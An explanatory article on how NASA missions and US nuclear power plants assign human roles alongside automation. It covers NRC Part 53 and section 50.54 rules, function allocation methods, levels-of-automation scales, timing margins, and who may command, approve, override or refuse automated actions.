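# Assigning human roles alongside automation: how NASA missions and power plants do it

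## What a role policy contains, and why NASA and power plants write one

A role policy is the set of written rules that defines who does, decides and monitors what in an operation that people share with software. Nuclear power plants and space missions are two of the best-documented examples. In both, software handles most of the minute-to-minute control, a mistake can kill people or wreck a machine that nobody can reach to repair, and the organisations involved publish much of what they write. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and regulates the plants, and NASA runs the missions. Neither agency has a document titled "role policy". The rules are spread across several documents, so finding out who may shut a valve or abort a landing requires knowing which document covers that decision.

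Organisations write these rules in advance because an emergency leaves no time to argue about who is in charge. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, an account of how NASA prepared its Moon flights, warned that failing to act because nobody settled who has the authority can do as much damage as taking the wrong action. Writing the rules also forced the whole planning team to coordinate and gave controllers and crews practice in the reasoning they would need for a failure that no rule covered.

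NASA's practice took shape in the Apollo mission rules, in which controllers, crews and managers agreed before launch what to do if something went wrong. American power plants had licensed operators long before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, but much of the present rulebook on control rooms and their crews dates from the rewriting that followed it. The NRC has since added Part 53 to its regulations, a licensing route for new reactor designs that took effect on 29 April 2026. Developers may choose it or either of two older routes, Parts 50 and 52, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a further overhaul, for existing and new plants, that would among other things make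 the licensing of control-room staff more flexible.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. People set goals for software and monitor it, while the software handles moment-to-moment control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did the most to establish the term. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes his 1992 definition, in which people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" and the computer closes the control loop itself. This means the computer measures the process, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference without waiting for a person.

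In a pressurised-water reactor at full power, for example, heat from the core boils water in large vessels called steam generators, and the water level in each vessel has to stay within a narrow band. A controller reads the level sensors and adjusts the feedwater valves to hold the target level without operator action. The reactor operator watches the trends and alarms, and can switch the controller to manual and move the valves directly.

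A Mars rover team cannot steer the rover in real time, because a radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars. The team on Earth studies the pictures and readings from the previous drive, agrees on a plan for the next Martian day and sends it in one batch. (Sending commands to a spacecraft is called uplink.) The rover then carries out the plan alone, using onboard software to steer around rocks, and the team learns the results hours later.

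In a text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's website, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a paper on how programmers oversee AI coding agents, uses a five-stage version of this scheme and shows how the stages loop. After intervening, the supervisor either instructs the machine again immediately or first learns from what happened and makes a new plan. A reactor operator can intervene and give new instructions within seconds. A Mars rover team can do this only about once per Martian day, so most of what would count as intervention in a control room becomes part of the next day's plan.

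NRC staff use the 2012 *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* to judge whether a plant's design suits the people who run it. The manual divides the supervision of a plant into monitoring, detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. It has no equivalent of programming or learning. In a plant, most of that happens before the shift begins, in the design office, in the writing of procedures and in training.

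The two operations differ in schedule as well as distance. Successive crews typically run a plant day and night for eighteen months or two years between refuellings, with the machine in the building next door. A mission has a launch date and an end, and its planners can schedule and rehearse the work in advance. Crewed flight near Earth falls somewhere between the two. Mission control can talk to the astronauts with almost no delay, and the astronauts can take the controls, but the link can fail.

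Sheridan did not think one model would fit every setting. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) describes supervisory control in chemical plants, ships, city trains, deep-sea robots and hospital monitoring as well as in reactors. Sheridan wrote in the HFES text that the proper human role in each setting is still difficult to understand, which is a fair reason for each organisation to define its own.

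### Function, role, authority, procedure, awareness duty

Everyday speech runs these five terms together. The feedwater valve is enough to pull them apart.

A function is something the whole system must achieve, whoever or whatever does it. The valve, for example, serves the function of removing heat from the core. The NRC's manual deliberately describes safety functions at this level, often without mentioning particular equipment or how much of the work people do. The next step, which engineers call function allocation, is to assign the function to people, automation or both.

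A role is the set of tasks that fall to whoever holds a position on a given shift. For example, the operator in the control room watches the feedwater trend. If someone needs to walk out to the pump to look for a leak, that would normally be an auxiliary operator, who works around the plant.

Authority is the recognised right to command, approve, override or refuse. A person does not gain it just by holding a role or being able to reach the equipment. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* gives the definitions for Part 53. It defines auxiliary operators as people who operate plant components but neither manipulate the controls nor direct anyone who does. "Controls" here means only the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the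 tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. An auxiliary operator may therefore open valves but has no right to move a control rod. NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* (2015), written for the companies that fly astronauts to the International Space Station, sets a similar limit. "Space flight participants", who are on board with no operational role, may work only the equipment that their own activities require.

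A procedure is a set of written steps, such as those for taking the feedwater valve from automatic to manual. Being able to follow it competently does not entitle someone to start it, or to depart from it when it does not fit the situation.

An awareness duty is a written obligation to watch, check, report or hand over particular information. Part 53, for example, covers equipment that isn't defined as a control but can still affect the reactor's power. Under the eCFR text, staff may operate this equipment only while someone with an operator's licence monitors plant conditions.

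### Situation awareness

Awareness duties exist to produce a state of mind, which researchers call situation awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review of ways to measure it, calls this the dominant framework in fields from aviation to health care. In the control room the levels might look like this:

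- Perception: the operator notices that a feedwater valve stands further open than it did an hour ago, although the water level has not moved.
- Comprehension: the operator works out that a pump is losing flow and that the controller is making up the loss by opening the valve.
- Projection: the operator foresees that the valve will soon be fully open, after which the level will fall and the reactor will shut itself down.

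The trouble is that the automatic control works properly throughout, so the value the operator cares about most stays steady until the controller reaches its limit.

The NRC's manual defines situation awareness slightly differently, as the degree to which the crew's picture of the plant matches the plant's actual condition. The difference matters for testing because a crew can be confident and unanimous but still be wrong about the plant. A policy can require an operator to read the valve position every hour, but it can't make the operator understand the reading. Part 53 addresses this problem partly through equipment, by requiring displays that show trends on demand and indicate when the plant is approaching a limit as well as when it has passed one.

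### The documents

The clearest short list of what a role policy must cover is paragraph (c) of section 53.730, which the eCFR publishes under the title *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. Anyone who applies for an operating licence under Part 53 must supply a concept of operations, the document that describes how people and automation will run the plant, and it must address:

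1. the plant's goals;
2. which parts of the plant's work fall to its operating staff, which to automation and which to the two together;
3. how the plant is to be staffed, and how its people qualify and train;
4. how the crew runs the plant when nothing is wrong;
5. how it deals with abnormal conditions and emergencies;
6. how the plant handles maintenance and changes to its equipment;
7. how it handles tests, inspections and surveillances (routine checks that equipment still works).

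The 2012 manual already had the first six items, nearly word for word, though its second item used "agents" where the rule now uses "automation". The manual is not legally binding, as the NRC notes in the manual's opening pages that only laws, regulations, licences and orders carry legal force. The list is now a legal requirement for plants licensed under Part 53.

A concept of operations is broad, and the other documents add the detail. The staffing plan sets out the posts needed to carry it out. The plan must also show how the people in those posts will cover support work, including maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry, the fire brigade, security and emergency response. The NRC approves it together with the licence. The technical specifications are part of the licence. They set the limits within which the crew may run the reactor and what the crew must do when safety equipment is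 out of service. They also specify which positions on a shift need a licensed person, because the older operator-licensing rule, Part 55 (eCFR), leaves that to them.

NASA wants each flight procedure to make clear who performs each action, especially where work passes between the crew and mission control, and to mark time-critical actions. The crew must also have instructions for essential tasks and emergencies in case it loses contact with the ground. Because some procedures will turn out to be wrong, NASA expects a process for changing them during a flight, in which engineers review the new version and, if time permits, test it on real or simulated hardware.

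NASA's flight rules settle what authority the controllers, control centres and crew have, what limits apply to hardware and people, what precautions to take against known hazards, and how to respond to particular failures. Power plants have no single equivalent document. Their technical specifications cover some of the same material, and their emergency procedures cover more of it.

A flight also needs an operations management plan, which specifies when a decision must go to managers. In NASA's example, the mission management team decides whether to proceed with a rendezvous after launch but delegates the decision on the final approach to the operations team.

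Part 53 is worded more strongly than NASA's standards for its commercial crews. It uses "must", while the NASA standards use "should", which NASA reserves for best practice. NASA invites companies to find other ways of meeting the standards, then reviews the results, partly by watching the company's simulations.

### The people

| Position | Where | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plant control room | Works the reactor's controls |
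| Senior operator | Plant control room | May work the controls, and directs the operators |
| Shift engineer | Plant | Advises the crew when it meets something outside its procedures and training |
| Flight controller | Mission control | Watches one part of the flight, such as electrical power or trajectory, and advises the flight director |
| Flight director | Mission control | Has overall responsibility for decisions during the flight |
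| Spacecraft communicator | Mission control | Speaks to the crew by radio on behalf of the whole control team |
| Crew commander | On board | Answers for the spacecraft and the safety of everyone in it |
| Rover planner | Earth | Writes and checks the commands that drive the rover and move its arm |
| Uplink lead | Earth | Leads the planning shift and answers for the commands that go to the rover |

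American plants usually call the shift engineer a shift technical advisor. Part 53 requires a shift engineer's expertise but does not specify a title. The advisor must know the plant and hold either a professional engineer's licence or a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science.

Part 53 also creates a position that does not fit the table, the generally licensed reactor operator. These operators work at plants with some new designs that meet the rule's criteria for a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", broadly a plant that can deal with an accident without depending on its operators to act. They may both work the controls and direct others of the same grade, so these plants do not have the old division between operator and senior operator.

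Operators and senior operators at American plants must hold a licence from the NRC, an agency outside the company that employs them. Flight controllers are instead certified by the organisation that runs the flight, and under NASA's standards their certificates should expire after a set period unless renewed.

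## Dividing the work between people and software

The first decision in a role policy is how much of the work to give to people. In the United States, the company that designs a power plant makes this decision, then explains its reasoning to the NRC's staff, who check it against chapter 4 of the NRC's 2012 manual. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a guide to the same subject. Planners of space missions also have to divide the work between the crew and the people on Earth.

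### The NRC's procedure

Designers start from the plant's two goals, protecting the public and generating electricity. They break each goal down until every branch ends in a piece of equipment or a human action. One branch in the manual runs from safety to removing heat from the reactor, then to a process called feed and bleed, in which pumps push cold water into the reactor while hot water escapes. The branch ends at the relief valve that lets the water out. There may be several ways to perform a function, and designers have to list them.

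They then analyse what each function requires. Take a steam generator tube rupture. Inside each steam generator, thin tubes keep the reactor's radioactive water apart from the clean water it boils. If a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam side and may reach the open air. Someone or something then has to isolate the damaged generator by closing the valves that connect it to the rest of the plant. Applied to that function, the manual's headings would give entries like these:

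- Purpose: keep radioactive water and steam inside the damaged generator.
- Signs that the plant needs it: radiation rises in one steam line, and the water level rises in one generator without extra feedwater.
- Signs that it is available: the isolation valves have power.
- Signs that it is running: the valves show as closed.
- Signs that it is working: steam has stopped flowing from that generator, and radiation readings beyond the valves are falling.
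- Signs that it can stop: the plant has cooled and lost pressure, so reactor water no longer leaks through the break.

Rough terms such as "high" and "rising" will do at this stage.

Next, designers assign each function a level of automation and give their reasons. The manual suggests automation when the response time is very short, the same action recurs many times, or control must be very precise. For example, if something has to happen within seconds of a pump failing, operators are unlikely to notice and respond in time. People should get the functions that need knowledge and judgement. They should also keep some functions so that they know the process well enough to step in, or so that they don't get bored. Existing practice, regulation, technical feasibility and cost also count as reasons. One reason can be enough, so a designer may justify an allocation by showing that it worked well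 in an older plant.

Designers must account for the work that automation leaves to people, who have to monitor the system, notice when it is failing and take over by hand if necessary. The NRC's reviewers also look at people's assignments as a whole, because an assignment that makes sense alone may clash with a person's others. The designer must describe everything that falls to people and show that the parts do not interfere with one another. In later chapters of the manual, designers break the human share into tasks and group the tasks into jobs, considering workload, whether each person can stay aware of what is happening in their area, and teamwork such as one operator checking another's actions.

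Designers revise the analysis throughout the plant's life, including whenever a modification changes how work is divided between people and software. New automation on the feedwater system, for example, may affect how well the crew does seemingly unrelated work.

### Giving a function to physics

Part 53 expands the list of what can perform a safety function. Section 53.730(d) in the eCFR requires applicants to show how the plant will satisfy its safety functions and to describe how they assign those functions to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent safety characteristics. The 2012 manual already mentioned "passive, self-controlling phenomena" but classified them as automatic systems.

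*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review by NRC staff, explains the new categories. An active feature, such as a motor-driven pump, needs outside power, signals or force. A passive feature is equipment that works through natural effects such as gravity or pressure differences. An inherent characteristic is a property of the reactor or its materials that removes a hazard without equipment. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the chain reaction slows down as the reactor gets hotter.

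The line between passive features and inherent characteristics is less clear in practice. The review lists natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water takes its place, as something passive features use, but later treats it as an inherent characteristic in a tube rupture example. The label matters because passive equipment still depends on people. A worker who leaves a bypass valve closed after maintenance, or reinstalls a part incorrectly, can stop the circulation.

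The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), interim guidance for staff who review Part 53 applications, addresses this problem in the control room. Operators can start a pump every month to check that it runs, but a passive system may have nothing to start, and opening its valves does not recreate the conditions that would drive it in an accident. Its flows are also slower and its temperatures lower, so operators may find it harder to tell whether it is working. The guidance therefore tells reviewers to check that the applicant has identified the human work that keeps such systems ready, including inspection, calibration and setting valves correctly, since passive cooling moves some of the human work from the control room to the maintenance department.

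Paragraph (d) applies to every applicant for a Part 53 operating licence, including those whose plants can deal with accidents without operators. It covers only safety functions, while the manual also covers generating electricity. It also does not require applicants to add up all the work that falls to people and check the total, a step that appears only in the non-binding manual.

### Scales for describing the split

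"Partly automatic" can mean almost anything, so researchers have built scales. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best known in 1978, in a study of people controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. In its familiar form it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
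5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It acts without involving anyone.

After a tube rupture, software at level 4 would recommend isolating generator B and leave the operator to close the valves. At level 5 it would close them itself once the operator agreed.

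A single number hides a lot, though, because software may do one part of a job completely and another part not at all. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by splitting the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation. For the tube rupture, one possible design looks like this:

- Acquiring information (high): sensors collect radiation and water-level readings from every generator without anyone asking.
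- Analysing information (medium): software flags that the level in generator B is rising although its feedwater has dropped.
- Choosing an action (low): the operator decides whether to isolate B, with the written procedure as a guide.
- Carrying it out (high): on one command, software closes the valves in the right order.

According to the NRC staff's review, the 2000 paper favoured automating the early stages and leaving people the authority to decide.

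The nuclear industry has its own scale. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, adapted it from the aviation researcher Charles Billings's work because his scheme best suited the variety of automation in plants. The table applies the scale's five levels to the tube rupture and gives the nearest equivalent of each among Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

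| Nuclear level | After a tube rupture | Nearest of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | The operator works out which generator is leaking and closes each valve | 1 |
| Shared operation | Software identifies the generator and recommends isolating it; the operator closes the valves | 4 |
| Operation by consent | Software closes the valves once the operator approves | 5 |
| Operation by exception | Software isolates the generator, but needs approval for critical decisions in circumstances defined beforehand, such as conflicting radiation readings | No exact match |
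| Autonomous operation | Software isolates the generator; the operator monitors and acts as backup where possible | 7 to 10 |

"By exception" has two meanings that a role policy can confuse. In the NRC staff's review, it corresponds to level 6, where the software acts unless somebody objects in time. In the nuclear scale, it means operators must approve critical decisions once an exceptional circumstance arises. If the operator does not answer, a level 6 system goes ahead, while a system built to the nuclear definition should wait. A policy that uses the phrase therefore has to state what happens when nobody responds.

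A system can change its level of automation. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a computerised procedure that normally runs a series of steps by consent and then stops for the operator. Operators may sometimes prefer to control each step themselves, which moves the procedure down to shared operation. Engineers call automation adaptable when people choose the level, and adaptive when the system changes the level itself, for example when its measurements suggest that an operator is overloaded.

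### Does a person have time?

A scale describes an allocation but does not show whether it will work. For actions that matter to safety, the NRC's manual has designers compare the time available with the time the crew needs. They get the first from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident and the second from a written sequence of the crew's tasks, both physical and mental. Designers then add a margin and justify its size, since the manual sets no fixed figure.

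Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that after a tube rupture the crew has 8 minutes before water fills the damaged generator and spills into the steam line. An operator needs 1 minute to detect the problem, 4 to diagnose it and 2 to close the valves:

1 + 4 + 2 = 7 minutes required

8 − 7 = 1 minute of margin

On paper, the operator succeeds if the diagnosis takes 4 minutes. At 5 minutes no margin remains, and at 6 the operator fails. Diagnosis is the hardest step to estimate, because it depends on which alarms sound first and what else is happening. Designers may base their estimates on interviews, mock-ups, computer models of human behaviour or panels of experts. When they rely on expert judgement, they should guard against bias, according to the manual. They may count only the alarms and controls that would still work in the accident, and they must include the time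 needed to call in any extra people.

So a margin of one minute is a strong reason to look at automation. Suppose software can detect and identify the leak in half a minute and close the valves in another half. The possible arrangements then compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Minutes required | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 |
| Software identifies the leak; the operator confirms it and closes the valves | 0.5 + 4 + 2 = 6.5 | 1.5 |
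| Software identifies the leak; the operator confirms it; software closes the valves | 0.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 5 | 3 |
| Software acts unless the operator vetoes within 5 minutes | 0.5 + 5 + 0.5 = 6 | 2 |
| Software acts alone | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 7 |

The second row saves very little time, because the operator still spends 4 minutes confirming what the software has found. Operators could save most of those minutes by accepting the software's answer at a glance, but then nobody would really have checked it. Shortening the veto period creates a similar problem. Cutting it from 5 minutes to 2 would add margin by finishing the job in 3 minutes, but an operator who needs 4 minutes to diagnose the rupture could only guess whether to veto.

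Leaving the software to act alone gives by far the largest margin, but the software could isolate a healthy generator by mistake, and the plant would then lose one of its routes for removing heat. Designers have to weigh that risk against the chance that a person acts too late. They can also change the plant. If a different design of generator took 20 minutes to fill, the manual arrangement would have 13 minutes to spare and the case for automating it would be much weaker.

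### Lists of what people and machines do well

Much of this reasoning goes back to Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who edited a 1951 report on air traffic control. The report listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. The first list included improvising, exercising judgement and recognising patterns, and the second included speed, strength and routine work. Engineers nicknamed the approach HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at". The manual's stated aim is still an allocation that uses human strengths and avoids human limitations.

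Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, collected the main complaints about the list. People and machines often perform a function together, so the list presents a false choice between them. The right choice also depends on context, which a general list leaves out. The list is dated as well, since its human column includes storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, which is no longer considered a human advantage over computers. But Kovesdi reported that engineers still find the list a useful starting point.

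Updating the list would address the complaint about its age, but not the objection that Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* They argued that the whole method wrongly assumes a designer can hand a task to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In their view, automation changes the work itself, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. The same criticism applies to the scales, which measure how much of a task people and machines each perform as though the task stayed the same.

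In the tube rupture, for example, an operator without automation compares radiation readings with water levels to work out which generator is leaking. Once software makes the diagnosis, the operator has a different job, judging whether the software is right. This requires some knowledge of how the program reaches its answer and what conditions might cause it to make a mistake. The operator also gets less practice at diagnosing leaks but still needs that skill when the software is wrong.

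The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 guidance describes an "automate all you can automate" philosophy among developers of advanced reactors, and warns that automation often shifts workload instead of lowering it. One of the nine principles in a white paper on the website of Patient Safety Learning, a health-care charity, is that automation nearly always changes people's role instead of removing it, often in ways nobody intended. Researchers have also run experiments to measure how people's performance changes with the degree of automation.

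The objection is strong against designers who only fill in a Fitts list. It is weaker against the NRC's full procedure, which requires designers to count the work of monitoring automation and look at the whole human role. The procedure's weakness is that designers allocate functions one at a time and only then look at the resulting job. By then they may have chosen the control system, and changing the allocation costs money.

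### The job that is left over

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers often automate because they regard operators as unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate. The remaining work can be an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody designed as a job.

Operators of automated systems almost always keep two duties, and Bainbridge thought people badly suited to both. One is monitoring the automatic system. People find it very hard to keep watching for a rare event, and designers installed the automation because it does the task better than the operator does. The other is taking over when the system fails. The operator most needs skill then, because the plant is behaving strangely, but skill fades without practice. She concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly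 ever needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

A chart by the NRC's own staff shows how a designer can end up giving people only the leftover functions. It appears in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson's slide presentation of the staff's review. The first question is whether safety requires complete automation. If it does, but complete automation is not achievable, the designer automates every function that can be automated and people get the rest, which is what Bainbridge warned about. If safety does not require complete automation, designers first decide what people must do. They may then automate whatever is left, automate only what machines do best, or automate nothing. Starting with people's tasks gives the designer at least a chance to make them into a sensible job.

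A leftover job can cause trouble even when every assignment looks reasonable. In the timing example, the operator needed 1 minute to notice the rupture. Suppose the designer has automated most of the control room's other work and given this operator the remainder, which includes approving routine valve tests at another desk. Noticing the rupture now takes 3 minutes, so the total rises to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 minutes, and the crew has only 8. An analyst who looked at only the rupture or only the valve tests would have approved the arrangement. Someone has to consider the two tasks together, and the NRC's check on the whole human role gives them a reason to.

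The same check matters more at smaller plants. Developers of advanced reactors may combine duties that several people hold at a large plant, and may let staff move around the site instead of staying in a control room. In its guidance, the NRC tells reviewers to check whether one person might need to be in two places at once.

### Replacing the old method

One reply to Dekker and Woods is to start with what people and software need to work as a team and allocate functions accordingly. *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) started from evidence that badly designed collaboration, including poor communication between operators and automation, leads to inattention, complacency and loss of skill. The 2010 nuclear guidance contains several teamwork requirements. Displays should show the automation's goals, progress and the basis for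 its reasoning. The system should alert people when an obstacle prevents it from meeting a goal, and when conditions are making it unreliable.

In a tube rupture, that would mean a screen showing which generator the software has identified, which readings led to that result and which valve it will close next. If a valve sticks, the operator should learn about it at once. A designer who can't meet these requirements for a function has a reason to automate less of it. The requirements are easier to test than a claim that machines are "better at" diagnosis, but they don't settle how to divide the work, because a well-designed display could accompany almost any level of automation on the scale.

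Kovesdi describes other methods that include the whole organisation in the analysis. In one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts model operators and equipment as a set of commands and feedback, then look for commands that would be unsafe. For the tube rupture, these might include isolating the wrong generator or closing the valves too late. Analysts can do this before anyone has decided which commands come from people and which from software.

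Kovesdi adds that most published methods assume a design from scratch, while the owner of an existing plant usually has to buy a commercial control system that allows only a few configurations. Few examples of complete allocations are public. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) provides one as a resource for the industry. It demonstrates function analysis and allocation for digital upgrades, and the laboratory's researchers carried it out with help from the operations team at Constellation Energy, a plant operator.

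The NRC has been reviewing the basis for its guidance. O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012), in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3*, reported that the manual's current edition revised the function allocation section to suit more modern automation. But according to Dickerson, the research behind that section comes mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and that research reviewed methods from 1951 to 1982.

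Work on updating the regulatory guidance for function allocation was published in 2025. At the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025) meeting in June, Brian Green, Theresa Buchanan and Amy D'Agostino of the NRC presented a paper on judging whether a plant's safety is independent of human performance. They suggested testing how well a design withstands human failures, in addition to asking who does what. *Function Allocation* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory paper from the same meeting, reported early findings from a search for methods that would give designers more than descriptions of roles. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) followed in September, in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting. The fullest account, the NRC staff's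 literature review, appeared on 31 December.

The staff screened 8,729 publications for that review and kept 123. About 39% of these described allocation only in words or categories, 24% used measurements or models, and 27% mixed the two. Measurement-based methods were not statistically significantly newer than the others. Most of the 123 favoured moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. All 111 publications that discussed how to keep people involved favoured allocations that change with circumstances over fixed ones.

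That unanimity deserves some caution. The staff discarded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 publications, and gave function allocation as an example of a topic that broad. They then used reference lists to find publications they had missed, and added 44. They also excluded opinion papers, which may have included some of the sharpest criticism of the whole approach. The search stopped at 2024, so the argument that people should keep making the decisions because software lacks judgement is based on older systems than those now on sale.

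The staff's conclusions differ in emphasis. Dickerson's slides say the methods do "not necessarily" need to change, since the old approach of matching tasks to strengths can accommodate a more capable machine. Passive features are harder to fit because they make no decisions and nobody assigns them tasks during an accident. The published review goes further and finds a fundamental gap. It proposes that designers list every action a plant needs without assuming who or what will perform it, then allocate the actions among people, intelligent software, and active and passive features together. Designers would also trace how a mistake in design or maintenance could spread from one of these to another. The proposal does not yet include a worked procedure that an applicant could follow.

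The NRC's 2026 guidance acknowledges that designers lack tools for deciding when and how to use new kinds of automation. NRC reviewers also lack full guidance on adaptive systems, including what should trigger a change in the level of automation. Until better methods exist, the guidance advises reviewers to look for other evidence that an allocation works, such as experience at similar facilities and tests of how people perform.

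## Deciding who may command, override or refuse

Dividing up the work does not settle who wins a disagreement. Suppose that after a tube rupture the software is about to isolate generator A, while the operator thinks the leak is in B. An allocation that gives the job to "operator and software together" does not show whose choice stands. That is a question of authority, which is easier to assign as four separate rights:

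- Command: to order an action or carry it out directly.
- Approve: to agree to an action that cannot start without that agreement.
- Override: to cancel or replace what automation is doing.
- Refuse: to turn down an order or request that comes from somebody else.

As with the two meanings of "by exception", the power to approve an action and the power to refuse it differ most when nobody responds. An action that needs approval cannot then go ahead, but one that somebody may only refuse can.

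### Command and consent in the control room

American plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52 take their basic rules on authority from section 50.54, a list of conditions that apply to every operating licence. The section dates from 1956. Its four paragraphs on authority in the control room, (i) to (l), have the same wording in the current eCFR as they had in 2008:

- (i) The company may let only licensed operators and senior operators work the controls. The exceptions are mainly for trainees with a licensed person beside them.
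- (j) Nobody may work other equipment that can affect the reactor's power or reactivity without the "knowledge and consent" of an operator or senior operator who is at the controls.
- (k) An operator or senior operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is running.
- (l) The company must name senior operators to direct the work of the licensed operators.

Paragraph (j) separates command from approval. For example, an auxiliary operator in the turbine hall who wants to test a steam valve phones the control room first. Opening the valve draws more steam, which cools the water returning to the reactor, and cooler water speeds up the chain reaction. The control room operator can refuse if they are already changing the reactor's power, and the test then waits. Neither a plant manager without a licence nor a licensed person elsewhere on the site can consent instead.

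### Breaking the licence in an emergency

The technical specifications limit what even a senior operator may order, but paragraph (x) makes an exception for emergencies. The company may take reasonable action that departs from the licence or the technical specifications if it is needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action that would give adequate protection is "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), at least a senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

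The technical specifications cap how fast the crew may cool the reactor, because rapid cooling stresses the steel vessel. In a hypothetical case, a pipe is leaking, the high-pressure pumps have failed, and the remaining pumps cannot push water in until the pressure falls. Cooling faster than the cap would lower the pressure sooner. The senior operator may not approve the faster cooling if another high-pressure pump is ready. If an engineer works out the next day that the crew could have rerouted water from a different system, the faster cooling was probably still lawful, since nobody could have seen that option at the time.

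Paragraph (y) requires a senior operator's approval "as a minimum," so a company can require a manager's approval too, but not in place of the senior operator's. The crew doesn't need the NRC's agreement first, but the company must report the departure to the agency within an hour.

Section 50.54 has a second exception, for national security emergencies, in which the national command authority sets the objective and passes it to the plant through the Commission. Paragraph (y) does not apply here, so the section does not require anyone at the plant to approve the action.

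### From consent to monitoring

Plants licensed under Part 53 instead follow section 53.740, which appears in the eCFR as *Facility licensee requirements*. As at the older plants, only people with the right licence may work the controls, and the emergency exception has almost identical wording. But at a self-reliant-mitigation facility, a generally licensed reactor operator can approve an emergency departure, so the approver need not supervise anyone.

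The larger change is that paragraph (e) requires only monitoring, while the old paragraph (j) required consent. The licensed person no longer has to know about a particular action beforehand, agree to it, or be at the controls.

In the steam valve example, the auxiliary operator could now open the valve without calling anyone. The licensed operator would see the power rise, work out why, and then decide whether to intervene. That operator could still stop the test, but only after it had begun to affect the reactor. A company can keep requiring the phone call in its own procedures, since the rule sets only a minimum.

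There is a reasonable case for the change. Requiring consent works for a person who can telephone the operator, but it works poorly for software, which may move a valve many times a minute. An operator who had to approve each movement would soon approve them all without looking. Operators at existing plants deal with this by consenting once, when they switch a controller to automatic. Some of the new designs also leave the operator little to do in an accident, so a missed call would matter less. But paragraph (e) covers every Part 53 plant, including those that depend on their operators in an accident, where losing a second opinion before the valve opens does matter.

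### Letting software refuse

Paragraph (f) goes further by covering load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match expected demand in response to outside signals. Section 50.54 does not currently allow this, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a guide to Part 53 by the law firm K&L Gates. At an older plant, grid controllers can ask for less power, but a licensed operator has to make the change.

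A Part 53 plant may follow the signal automatically if something can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation or that the state of the equipment rules out. The eCFR text lists three candidates and requires at least one of them:

- an automatic protection system, set to act earlier than the plant's ordinary protection has to;
- an automated control system;
- a licensed operator.

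Suppose one of the plant's cooling pumps is out of service, which limits the reactor to 60 percent power, and the grid's computer requests 80 percent. (The numbers are invented.) A control system would stop raising power at 60 percent and reject the rest of the request. A protection system would act only once power passed its own limit, perhaps 65 percent, and would then cut power or shut the reactor down. An operator would read the request and decline it. But an operator who needs four minutes to diagnose a problem, or who is at another desk, may not meet the "immediately" requirement.

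Since one candidate is enough, it does not have to be a person. Paragraph (f) also suspends paragraph (e) during load following, so no licensed person has to monitor these changes. A signal from the grid can therefore command a change in power, software can carry it out, and software can be the only thing able to refuse it. The plant still has to keep the staff its approved staffing plan requires, and they may well be watching, but the rule no longer guarantees them a part in the decision.

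People still make the judgement behind each refusal, but they make it months or years earlier, when engineers choose the limits and write them into the control system. The advantages are that the limits apply in the same way at any hour and that a grid controller short of electricity cannot get another 10 percent by arguing for it. The weakness is that the software refuses only what its designers foresaw and its sensors detect. If a faulty sensor shows the broken pump as running, the control system will accept the demand for 80 percent. Paragraph (f) does not require the system that refuses demands to use different sensors from the system that follows them, although other design rules may.

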